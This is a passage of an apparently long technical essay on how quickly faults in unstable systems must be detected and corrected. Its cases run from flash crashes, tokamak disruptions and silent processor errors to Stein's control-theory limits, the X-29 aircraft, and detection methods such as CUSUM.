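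Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four very volatile months. Sweep orders started 68 per cent of them, and 28 per cent fitted neither of the two causes the researchers tested. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders. The researchers chose the months with the most events, so sweep orders may matter less in calmer markets.

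Many mini flash crashes may not involve programs reacting to each other. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,529 events in large American stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single order, which a person could have placed, moved the best available price by at least half a per cent. Braun and colleagues had timestamps accurate only to one second, so they had to space the trades within each second evenly. The journal version, Braun and colleagues (2018), claims only that most events are "not necessarily" due to feedback between fast traders.

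Later work from the same research group, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), used much finer timestamps and counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines stock had 444 of the 2021 events on one day, when traders rushed to buy back shares they had bet against. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps came after little trading. Both findings suggest that events happen when few orders are waiting and even a modest trade can move the price a long way. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it matters little who the traders are, since anyone can cancel orders and leave a gap in those waiting.

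Large orders in thin markets therefore explain more of these events than crowds of programs do, although crowding could explain some of the rest. Whatever the cause, nobody can intervene once an event has begun, and the damage can last. In about 30 per cent of the events that Braun and colleagues studied, the price had recovered less than a fifth of its change 100 trades later. The cause still affects the remedy, because the sender of a large order, or the exchange, can check its size against the waiting orders before it executes.

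### Losing control of a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. In a disruption, the fields no longer hold the plasma, which heats the walls and puts large forces on the vessel. According to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the international reactor under construction in France.

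ITER will respond to a coming disruption by firing frozen pellets that shatter on the way into the plasma. At full power, the pellets must cut the heat load by at least 90 per cent and the forces on the vessel by a factor of two to three, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2025). In tests of this method on ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, the stage before the plasma lost its heat lasted between 0.5 and 15 milliseconds, and the electric current took 8.2 to 13.3 milliseconds to fall by a fifth, according to *Evolution of SPI-induced disruptions in ASDEX Upgrade* (2026).

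Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, set a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption for an alarm that triggers pellet injection. Operators would rather avoid the disruption by winding the plasma down in a controlled way, but that takes much longer. Some warning signs appear only tens of milliseconds ahead, while a build-up of impurities can develop over hundreds of milliseconds. On J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, a system that closes a gas valve when it predicts a disruption gave an average warning of about 40 milliseconds, according to *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026). If ITER's warnings averaged no more than that, many would come too late.

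Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained programs to estimate the chance of a disruption within a fixed time, because an alarm doesn't depend on what might happen much later. On data from three tokamaks, their preferred method outperformed deep-learning models that estimate the full time to disruption. But alarm performance was limited on two of the three devices and varied strongly between training runs.

An alternative is to keep the plasma from becoming unstable. Seo and colleagues tried this on DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion device in the United States. They targeted the tearing instability, the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma's magnetic surfaces break. In a run with a conventional controller, the instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. A later analysis showed that a prediction model could have forecast the instability about 200 milliseconds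 before it began, which is less time than a person needs to react to a simple signal.

The researchers trained an AI controller by trial and error on a model of the plasma. It adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape, and it received a reward for the result predicted 25 milliseconds later:

reward = plasma pressure, if T < k
reward = k − T, otherwise.

The controller learned to raise the pressure, which fusion needs, but to back off before the predicted likelihood of a tearing instability reached the highest level the researchers would accept.

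With k at 0.5 or 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the run. With k at 0.2, the most cautious setting, an instability developed at 5.5 seconds. The model forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, early enough to act on, but the controller could not lower the beam power because it was already at a minimum that engineers had set for another reason. Seo and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and they tested each setting in only one run.

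A later DIII-D system aims microwaves at the place where a tearing instability is likely to form. One microwave source turns towards that place when the predicted risk passes 10 per cent, and a second follows at 20 per cent. The prediction takes 0.6 milliseconds, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), but steering the mirror that aims the microwaves takes about 100 milliseconds, so a faster predictor would save almost no time. The system is too slow for sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can cause a disruption in less than a millisecond.

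Earlier detection would help more. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) describes a program that analysed recordings from two related DIII-D runs. In the run where the instability developed, the program flagged activity 0.7 seconds before onset. In the run where microwaves suppressed it, the program flagged new activity afterwards, so a controller would have to keep monitoring after first suppressing the instability. A 0.7-second lead gives a person enough time to choose between two buttons and leaves about 150 milliseconds for the machine to act.

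### Finding a nanometre flaw on a whole wafer

Chip factories have more time than fusion operators, but they have to find much smaller signs of trouble. They build chips on silicon discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. A flaw about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide can ruin a chip. The smallest detail a person can see at reading distance is about 6,000 times larger, so the wafer would have to be enlarged to 1.8 kilometres across before the flaw became visible.

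A wafer carries many copies of the same chip, so an inspection machine can photograph the same spot on neighbouring chips, subtract one image from another and flag any difference. Comparing three chips shows which one has the flaw. The flaw is much smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the image can't show its shape, only a spot that scatters slightly more or less light than it should. The light scattered by a very small particle is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters 1/64 as much.

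False alarms limit how sensitive the machine can be. If each pixel covers a square 50 nanometres wide, a wafer contains about 28 trillion pixels. A machine that wrongly flagged only one pixel in a million would raise about 28 million false alarms per wafer. Factories therefore filter the results and send a selection of the flagged spots to an electron microscope, which can show a flaw's shape. The microscope is too slow to replace the first scan. One beam reading 100 million pixels a second, each 10 nanometres wide, would take about 80 days to scan the whole wafer.

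Comparing neighbouring chips can also miss a flaw in the mask that prints the pattern, because every chip made with that mask can have the same flaw, and subtracting the images then shows no difference. To catch this, the factory has to compare the chip with its original design.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

A flawed chip can pass the factory's tests and give wrong answers years later. Hochschild and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Cores that don't count* (2021). A processor's cores carry out its calculations, and the researchers found a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. These cores sometimes returned a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The errors often appeared only for certain operations or under certain conditions.

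One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and reversed the same mistake when decrypting it. Tests run only on that core missed the problem, but any other machine that decrypted the data got gibberish. As with the flawed mask, comparing two results doesn't reveal an error that both contain. The company looked for faulty cores using automatic tests across its machines and reports from engineers who suspected a particular core. Further testing confirmed only about half of those suspicions, and the rest were false alarms or faults that the testers could not reproduce.

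Such errors have many chances to do harm when large AI models are trained, because thousands of processors work for weeks on one result. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect training every week or two (*TrainSDC*, 2026). To measure the effect of real faults, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained machines that a cloud provider's automatic checks had removed from service. They ran the same training on these and on healthy machines, and controlled the calculations so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Most errors were small, but some models ended up with different internal values, and in some runs the training loss, which measures how badly a model is doing, jumped suddenly.

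The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while others distort later steps and leave lasting damage. An engineer watching a chart of the loss could spot a jump, but couldn't tell that the model had ended up slightly worse than it should have been.

Monitors can check the calculations themselves. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers, and a long-established shortcut can check the result. If C = A × B, then adding up each column of A and multiplying the resulting row by B must give the column totals of C. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, the multiplication takes a billion steps and the check takes about three million. Because computers round numbers, the check has to allow a small difference between the totals, and it misses errors smaller than that. Repeating the whole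 calculation on another machine catches more errors but doubles the amount of computation.

Checking only the outcome of each training step can take less computation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for harmful changes to the model and repeats the latest step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest models have many times more, and this kind of monitor may miss slow drift.

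### Implants that respond to seizures

Electrodes in the brain can detect an approaching seizure as a change of some microvolts before the patient feels anything, and the seizure may spread within seconds. The RNS System, an implant from the American company NeuroPace, treats people whose seizures drugs don't control. It sits in the skull and records continuously through two leads with four contacts each.

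Among the detection methods that *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* lists is line length, which adds up the changes between successive measurements of the brain signal:

L = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|.

L rises when the waves become taller or more frequent, and both can happen as a seizure begins. The doctor chooses which patterns trigger the device. When the device detects one, it sends a burst of pulses without any decision by the patient. The burst typically has 10 to 40 pulses and lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, at a rate of 100 to 200 pulses a second.

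In the main trial, surgeons implanted the device in 191 adults, and for 12 weeks neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which devices were active. Seizures fell by 37.9 per cent with stimulation and by 17.3 per cent without it, according to *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*. The share of patients whose seizures at least halved did not differ between the groups. The reduction in seizures reached 44 per cent after one year and 53 per cent after two, and a nine-year study cited in *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* found a median reduction of 75 per cent. These later figures have no untreated comparison group, so part of the improvement may have other causes.

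*Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* argues that stopping individual seizures can't be the whole explanation for how the implant helps. Most patients receive hundreds to thousands of bursts of stimulation a day, far more than they have seizures, and clear recordings of a burst stopping a seizure are uncommon. The benefit also builds up over years, whereas a heart defibrillator works at once. Doctors now generally set the device to respond to abnormal activity between seizures, according to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*. The trial therefore supports stimulation as a treatment, but it is much weaker evidence that the implant helps by responding to each seizure in time to stop it.

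### Fast throughout, or fast only at the end

A transistor's short circuit is fast from start to finish. Other problems build up slowly and speed up only at the end. At Milford Haven, liquid collected in the vessel long before the alarm flood. A worn bearing may warm up for a week and then seize within seconds.

People can act early on a slow build-up if a monitor shows it to them. A fault that doubles in size at regular intervals is about a thousandth of its final size ten doublings before it does harm. A sensor that can detect it at that size gives people ten days to act if the fault doubles daily, but only ten milliseconds if it doubles every millisecond. With the faster fault, people have to act before it begins, for example by running a plasma at lower pressure. The DIII-D tokamak stayed stable under conventional control when researchers did this, but its performance was lower.

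Early signs are also false alarms more often than late ones. An unnecessary burst from the epilepsy implant does little harm. But shutting down a refinery unit is expensive, so operators have a reason to wait for stronger evidence, even if waiting uses up the hours in which they could still shut it down safely.

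## How fast must a response be?

After a monitor detects a fault, the fault keeps changing until the correction takes effect. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems automatically, shows how much delay is tolerable.

Most automatic responses use feedback, in which a controller repeatedly measures how far a system is from where it should be and applies a correction. Delay harms feedback because the correction is based on a state that has already changed. Someone who finds a shower too cold turns up the heat, feels no difference while the hot water is still in the pipe, turns it up further and gets scalded. The shower's temperature would settle if they left the tap alone, but in an unstable system a small deviation grows unless something corrects it, so waiting makes it worse.

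### How far a problem can grow and still be recoverable

Small deviations in an unstable system usually grow in proportion to their size. If the growth rate is p, a deviation of x₀ grows to x₀e^(pt) after t seconds, where e is about 2.718. If the loop's latency is τ, the deviation is e^(pτ) times larger when the correction takes effect than when the monitor measured it.

The correction also has a maximum strength, because a motor can push only so hard. Write the deviation as x and the correction as u, which can't exceed U in either direction:

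dx/dt = px + u.

Suppose the monitor detects a positive deviation x₀ and the controller responds as strongly as it can, with u = −U. The correction takes effect after τ, when the deviation has reached x₀e^(pτ). From then on

dx/dt = px − U,

so the deviation shrinks only if px is less than U, or x is less than U/p. Beyond that point, the deviation grows faster than the strongest correction can reduce it. Recovery is therefore possible only if

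x₀e^(pτ) < U/p, or x₀ < (U/p)e^(−pτ).

If a deviation grows at a rate of 6 per second, a control loop with a latency of 0.05 seconds can recover from it only if it is no larger than 74 per cent of U/p when detected. With a latency of 0.3 seconds, roughly that of a person, the limit falls to 17 per cent.

Solving for the delay gives the time budget:

τ < (1/p) ln(U / (p x₀)).

The time available for a response is the time the deviation takes to grow from its size at detection to the point of no return. Doubling the strength of the correction adds only the time the deviation takes to double. Halving the size at which the monitor detects the deviation adds the same amount, but causes more false alarms. If the growth rate p is 6 per second, either change adds 0.12 seconds, which is less than a person's reaction time on even the simplest task.

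A deviation just inside the limit also takes longer to correct. If it has reached 90 per cent of U/p when the correction takes effect, bringing it back to zero takes 2.3/p seconds, or 0.38 seconds at this growth rate. Another disturbance in that time could push it past the limit.

### What happens when the correction is too weak

Stein (1989), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published as Stein (2003), warned control engineers that controls of limited strength or speed can stabilise an unstable system only if its deviations are small enough. He showed the effect of limited speed with a simulation of the X-29, an American research aircraft whose nose would swing up or down without constant correction. The simulated aircraft followed small commands, although it overshot them by about 100 per cent. With larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very slight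 further increase in the command made the aircraft diverge. The aircraft's handling would therefore give a pilot little warning.

The Swedish Gripen fighter was also unstable, but its deviations grew about half as fast as the X-29's. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations during which its control surfaces could not move fast enough. Engineers redesigned the control program, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, and they had to redesign the program again.

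Stein's most serious example is the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At low power, the reactor was unstable because steam replaced water in its tubes, which strengthened the reaction and produced more steam. Operators had let the power fall well below the permitted minimum, withdrawn nearly all the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the steam began to build up, the controller drove in the available rods at their maximum speed. Stein estimated from the power record that p was 1.5 to 2 per second, so the power was doubling every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds and increased by a factor of 4 to 7 in each second that the rods were moving.

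The power would have less than doubled during a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, so quicker detection at that stage would have helped little. Stein blamed corrections that were too weak and too slow. He argued that the shutdown circuits, if they had been on, would have stopped the reactor before the growth began. Investigators later found that the rods' graphite ends also briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core.

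### Balancing a stick on the hand

A strong enough correction can still fail because the measurements behind it contain errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show how delay magnifies these errors, using an upright stick that a person balances on a hand. They treat the stick as a weight on a moving cart. If the stick is much lighter than the arm, its growth rate is approximately

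p = √(g/l),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and l is the effective length, which is two thirds of the real length.

They prove that if measurement errors reach the controller after a delay τ, then for some frequency of error

amplification ≥ e^(pτ),

whatever the controller does. The proof has three steps. To hold the stick up, the response must exactly match a deviation growing as e^(pt), or part of the growth would remain. The delay makes the controller's view of that growing deviation too small by a factor of e^(pτ), so the rest of the loop has to make up the same factor. By a standard mathematical result, a loop that amplifies a growing signal this much must amplify some steady oscillation at least as much.

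Leong and Doyle use 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay for this task, in which the person also has to choose which way to move.

For l = 1 m, p = 3.13 per second and e^(pτ) = 2.6.

For l = 0.25 m, p = 6.26 per second and e^(pτ) = 6.5.

The real sticks would be 1.5 metres and 37.5 centimetres long. If the eye's estimate of position wavers by 2 millimetres at the worst frequency, the long stick sways by at least 5 millimetres and the short one by at least 13.

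This fits what people find when they try it. A short stick falls faster than a tall one and is harder to balance, although many expect the opposite because tall objects tip over easily. Stein told his audience that he could easily balance a long stick, had more trouble with a shorter one and could not balance a very short one. A pencil 18 centimetres long has an amplification of at least 15. Weight matters much less, because a heavy stick falls no faster. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar should be no harder to balance than a light stick, although it would soon tire the arms.

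The comparison is only qualitative. The formula doesn't give the length at which people fail, which also depends on how accurately they see and move. The 0.3-second delay is also a round figure, and other studies of stick balancing have estimated delays of 0.22 to 0.23 seconds. At 0.22 seconds, the minimum amplifications fall to 2.0 and 4.0, so the short stick's minimum is still twice the longer one's.

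The position of the measurement matters too. If a person looks below the stick's effective length and can't see the rest, the minimum amplification is larger by a factor of

(q + p) / (q − p), with q = √(g / (l − l₀)),

where l₀ is the height of the point they are looking at. Looking halfway up the effective length of the long stick multiplies the minimum by 5.8, from 2.6 to about 15. That makes it as hard to balance as the pencil. The bottom of the stick can look still while the top is moving, so a quick reading from the wrong place may be worse than a slower one from the right place.

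### A working limit on delay

The bound gives the least amplification that any controller must accept but does not say how much is too much. A university course page, *Limitations for SISO systems*, derives two rough limits for ordinary design. Both concern bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which a loop can respond effectively. To keep the worst amplification of measurement errors below 2, the bandwidth must exceed 2p. A delay of τ keeps it below about 1/τ. Both can hold only if

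2p < 1/τ, or τ < 1/(2p).

The longest acceptable delay is therefore about 0.7 of a doubling time, which is 0.08 seconds if p is 6 per second and 0.16 seconds for the long stick. People react more slowly than this and still balance the stick, but with larger swings than an engineer would normally accept.

The rule also shows which problems a person can control directly. For an alert person making a continuous, practised correction with a delay of 0.3 seconds, p should be below about 1.7 per second, which means a doubling time of at least 0.42 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to understand an alarm should be relied on only for deviations that take at least about 40 seconds to double.

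### What feedback cannot remove

A faster controller can reduce some disturbances and make others worse. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found the rule behind this while working on amplifiers and published it in 1945. It uses the sensitivity S, which is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. Feedback halves the effect when S is 0.5 and doubles it when S is 2. S depends on the disturbance's frequency ω, measured in radians per second (one full cycle is about 6.28 radians).

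Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of S over all frequencies. For a stable system the total is zero, so the reductions at some frequencies exactly balance the amplification at others. For an unstable system with one growth rate p,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Several unstable growth rates add together. The total is now positive, so there is always more amplification than reduction. The formula holds for every controller that stabilises the system, provided the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in real equipment.

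Stein compared the amplification to dirt that a designer can dig out of one frequency range only by piling it up in another. An unstable system comes with extra dirt. In theory, the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range that it did no harm. But real sensors, motors and structures respond predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

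Responding faster can make control worse, even in a stable system. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared settings for the controller of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. Raising the bandwidth by half made the controller respond faster and suppress slow disturbances better. But the peak sensitivity, the most that the controller amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, rose from 1.92 to 3.29, so disturbances at 1 to 2 radians per second came through more strongly. They found that some satellites point most accurately with a bandwidth well below the highest that standard safety margins allow.

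### The X-29 aircraft

Stein used Bode's integral to explain why the X-29 was so hard to control. Its wings swept forwards and it had small extra wings near its nose, a layout that made it more efficient. The lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so if the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers wanted the mild instability this caused at supersonic speeds, but at lower speeds the lift moved forwards and the instability became much stronger. At those lower speeds p reached 6 per second, so a deviation doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick of about 30 centimetres, and didn't expect a pilot to manage it for long.

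The factor e^(pτ) is 6.0 for a human delay of 0.3 seconds and 1.35 for an automatic system's delay of 0.05 seconds. The automatic system can therefore work with much less precise measurements. It can also recover from disturbances 4.5 times as large, if its controls are equally strong.

Bode's integral gives a similar picture. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. He assumed a simple shape for S, which rises steadily up to a frequency Ω₁, stays at its peak up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ and then returns to 1. The lowest possible peak is then

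S_peak = exp((πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ).

If the controller did not reduce slow disturbances, Ω₁ would be zero and the peak would be 1.6. The X-29 needed good control up to about 3 radians per second, which raises the peak to 1.73. Stein estimated that a person has an available bandwidth of 10 to 15 radians per second, which gives a peak of at least 3.5 to 6.6. The delay bound measures the amplification of sensor errors and Bode's integral measures the effect of disturbances, but by both measures the amplification is several times greater with a person than with an automatic controller.

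A peak of 1.73 was already uncomfortably high. Military rules called for a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full cycle. Stein's best design reached 35 degrees, and no team found an acceptable controller that met the standard rules. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the rules for it. It had three digital computers with three simpler analogue backups, and made 374 test flights without an accident before it retired in 1992. Stein regretted that the teams had argued over designs for years when a short calculation would have shown the difficulty at the start.

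### NASA's re-examination and the X-59

In a 2025 NASA paper, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked Stein's analysis against detailed models of the X-29. Stein was right that the available bandwidth was 40 radians per second, but he wrongly attributed this limit to bending of the aircraft's structure and the rate at which its computers took readings. Grauer found that the structure began to bend at about 70 radians per second and that the computers were fast enough. The limit came mainly from the control program and the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces. Part of the program anticipated the aircraft's motion and raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 radians per second to 40. Available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware.

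The X-29 was also less robust in the detailed models than Stein had estimated. In fast, low flight, where p was 5.1 per second, the main control system had a peak sensitivity of 2.7 and a phase margin of 35 degrees at a frequency of 14.3 radians per second. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency shows that another 43 milliseconds of delay would have made the aircraft unstable. The required phase margin of 45 degrees would have allowed 55 milliseconds at the same frequency.

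Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its highest growth rate is about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's and about the same as the long stick's. But its structure begins to bend at about 33 radians per second, also about half the X-29's figure, so it is not much easier to control. When Grauer estimated the available bandwidth from the hardware alone, Stein's formula gave overly optimistic results. The peak sensitivities in the detailed models suggested that the aircraft would struggle to meet the usual margins, but Grauer calculated the margins directly and found them adequate. He concluded that Stein's method explains the difficulty well but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

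### How much information control needs

A controller also needs enough information about the system. Suppose it knows the angle of an aircraft's nose to within a range of one degree. After one doubling time, that range has grown to two degrees, because an error in the estimate grows just as a deviation does. One bit of information, such as whether the nose is in the upper or lower half of the range, brings it back to one degree. The controller therefore needs at least one bit per doubling time, or

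R ≥ p / 0.69 bits per second.

This is the data-rate theorem for a system with one unstable growth rate. If there are several, their required data rates add up. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), researchers first proved the theorem for systems with one variable, and Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to several variables with disturbances of limited size. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005), Nair and Evans showed that even when disturbances have no upper limit, the same threshold determines whether a controller can keep the average squared deviation from growing without end.

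The theorem gives the minimum rate under ideal conditions. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that unknown disturbances or slow communication can raise the required rate but not lower it. Keeping the deviation small, as a pilot would want, takes more information than just keeping it from growing without limit.

The early versions assumed that a sensor measured the system perfectly and that information was lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the same minimum applies to the sensor. If a sensor delivers less than this minimum about the growing part of the system, no later processing can make up the shortfall. With some sensors, meeting the minimum may not be enough, because the remaining uncertainty has an irregular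 shape that takes extra information to reduce.

For the X-29, the theoretical minimum is 6/0.69, or about 8.7 bits per second. This is close to the estimate of 10 bits per second for deliberate human behaviour, but the comparison is only suggestive. The human estimate is rough and leaves out the unconscious control of movement that a practised pilot relies on. A real controller would need more than the minimum, and a pilot also has to navigate and talk on the radio. The delay is a better reason not to have a pilot stabilise the X-29 by hand.

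| System | Growth rate p, per second | Doubling time | Growth in 0.3 s | Growth in 0.05 s | Least information, bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reactor, final power rise | 1.5 to 2 | 0.35 to 0.46 s | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 1.1 times | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| X-59, worst case | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 4.5 |
| Stick, effective length 1 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.6 times | 1.2 times | 4.5 |
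| X-29, worst case | 6 | 0.12 s | 6.0 times | 1.35 times | 8.7 |
| Stick, effective length 0.25 m | 6.3 | 0.11 s | 6.5 times | 1.4 times | 9.0 |

All these data rates are tiny for a computer, which can receive millions of bits per second. But a monitor with plenty of data can still fail if the data arrive late or describe the wrong part of the system.

### Where the simple models stop working

The formulas assume a linear system, in which doubling the deviation doubles its rate of growth. Most real systems behave like this only near one operating point. The Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power but stable at full power, so a growth rate measured in one condition would have been wrong in the other. Growth also slows when a fire runs out of fuel or an infection runs out of people to infect. A growth rate is most useful when measured recently and under the conditions the controller must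 handle.

Holding a linear system at a point takes the same minimum data rate as bringing it back from far away. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that these are different problems in a nonlinear system. The minimum for holding a nonlinear system at a point follows from its growth rates near that point, but this does not show what data rate it would need to recover from a large disturbance.

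A person's delay also varies, which the formulas don't account for. In *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control*, Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov (2018) asked students to balance an on-screen stick that was invisible while nearly upright. When the stick could appear on either side, the students' average delays ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 seconds, and one person's delays could vary from about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. A deviation of the long stick grows by a factor of 4.8 in 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 in 0.3 seconds, so an occasional slow response does much more harm than the average delay suggests.

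When students knew which side the stick would appear on, some began to move before they could see it, one of them by an average of 0.44 seconds. Anticipation can therefore cancel the delay when people can predict a disturbance, but it does not help with a sudden gust or an error in what they see.

Delay can even prolong balance for a while. In Hosaka, Ohira and colleagues (2006), *Balancing with Noise and Delay*, a simulated walker took random steps that tended to carry it away from a starting point, with the direction of each step depending on where it had been some time earlier. With the best choice of delay, the walker took about 1.7 times as long to reach a set distance as it did with no delay, because it sometimes stepped back towards the start after crossing to the other side. The researchers suggest that people balancing real sticks may benefit from a similar effect, since more than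 98 per cent of the intervals between successive hand movements are shorter than the estimated delay of the nervous system. The walker still escaped eventually, so the effect would be useful mainly where a little extra time lets another response take over.

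## How soon can a monitor raise the alarm?

Part of a control loop's latency is the time the monitor needs to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so a monitor that raises the alarm at the first slightly high reading will often be wrong. Waiting for more readings reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Mathematicians have worked out the best possible compromise, which depends on how much each reading reveals about the fault, and some readings don't show the fault at all.

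### What happens between readings

Most monitors measure at intervals and may miss an event that starts and ends between two measurements. Some instruments keep a running total instead, which records the event but doesn't show how short and intense it was.

Computer networks can lose data in bursts of traffic too short to show up in routine monitoring. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, measured traffic in a data centre and found that more than 70 per cent of bursts lasted at most tens of microseconds. According to the researchers' slides, network operators typically collect traffic counts every couple of minutes. A burst that fills a link for 50 microseconds raises the link's two-minute average by less than one two-millionth of its capacity, even if the burst overloads a switch and data is lost.

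A fast oscillation can also look like a slow one, an effect engineers call aliasing. It makes the wheels of a car on film seem to turn slowly or backwards. To avoid it, an instrument has to take more than two readings per cycle. If it takes r readings a second, an oscillation of frequency f between r/2 and r appears to have frequency r − f.

*Identifying Oscillations Injected by Inverter-Based Solar Energy Sources* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a voltage oscillation of about 8 cycles a second that engineers at Dominion Energy, an American electricity company, found near solar plants in data from 2020. In summer it began around 6 in the morning and stopped around 8 in the evening. Those data had 30 readings a second. Data with 60 readings a second showed the oscillation at 22 cycles a second, which appears as 8 when there are only 30 readings a second (30 − 22 = 8). A frequency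 of 38 would also appear as 22 at 60 readings a second (60 − 38 = 22), but recordings at 960 readings a second confirmed that the true frequency was 22.

The instruments could report 60 readings a second, but Dominion kept only 30 a second to save storage, according to a presentation to NASPI (2022), a North American group that works on these instruments. Most North American utilities also use 30, to save communication costs. At that rate, an oscillation of 29 cycles a second would appear as 1 cycle a second. Generators in different regions often swing against each other at about 1 cycle a second, so engineers could look for the cause in the wrong place.

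Smoothing can also hide fast changes. Grid instruments estimate the size and timing of the voltage from a short stretch of its waveform, which makes fast oscillations look smaller in the readings. Thousands of processors training an AI model work in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, warn that the instruments can underestimate the resulting oscillations, which matters if a utility limits their size. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, prove that the smoothing leaves common detection methods largely unaffected. Both can be right, because a monitor can detect an oscillation reliably and still underestimate its size. Recording the full waveform would give the correct size but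 produce far more data to send and process.

### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading crosses a limit. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and the readings follow a bell curve around a normal average. To keep false alarms to one a year, the limit has to be about 5.4 standard deviations above the average. If a fault then raises the average by one standard deviation, a reading will cross the limit only about once every two days.

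In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a much faster method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It has four steps:

1. Give each reading a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the reading would be with the fault than without it.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

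In symbols,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ))),

where xₜ is the latest reading, and p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities with and without the fault. For a fault that raises the average by one standard deviation, the score is x − 0.5, with x measured in standard deviations above normal.

| Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
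| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

No single one of these readings is remarkable. Scores average −0.5 when there is no fault, so the total keeps resetting to zero. Once the fault begins, they average +0.5 and the total climbs. Without the reset, a day of normal readings would leave the total at about −43,000, and after the fault began, the total would take another day just to get back to zero.

### The shortest possible delay

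Let N be the average number of readings between false alarms, and D the average score of a reading once the fault is present. D measures how much information each reading carries about the change. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden showed that when N is large, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

delay = ln(N) / D readings.

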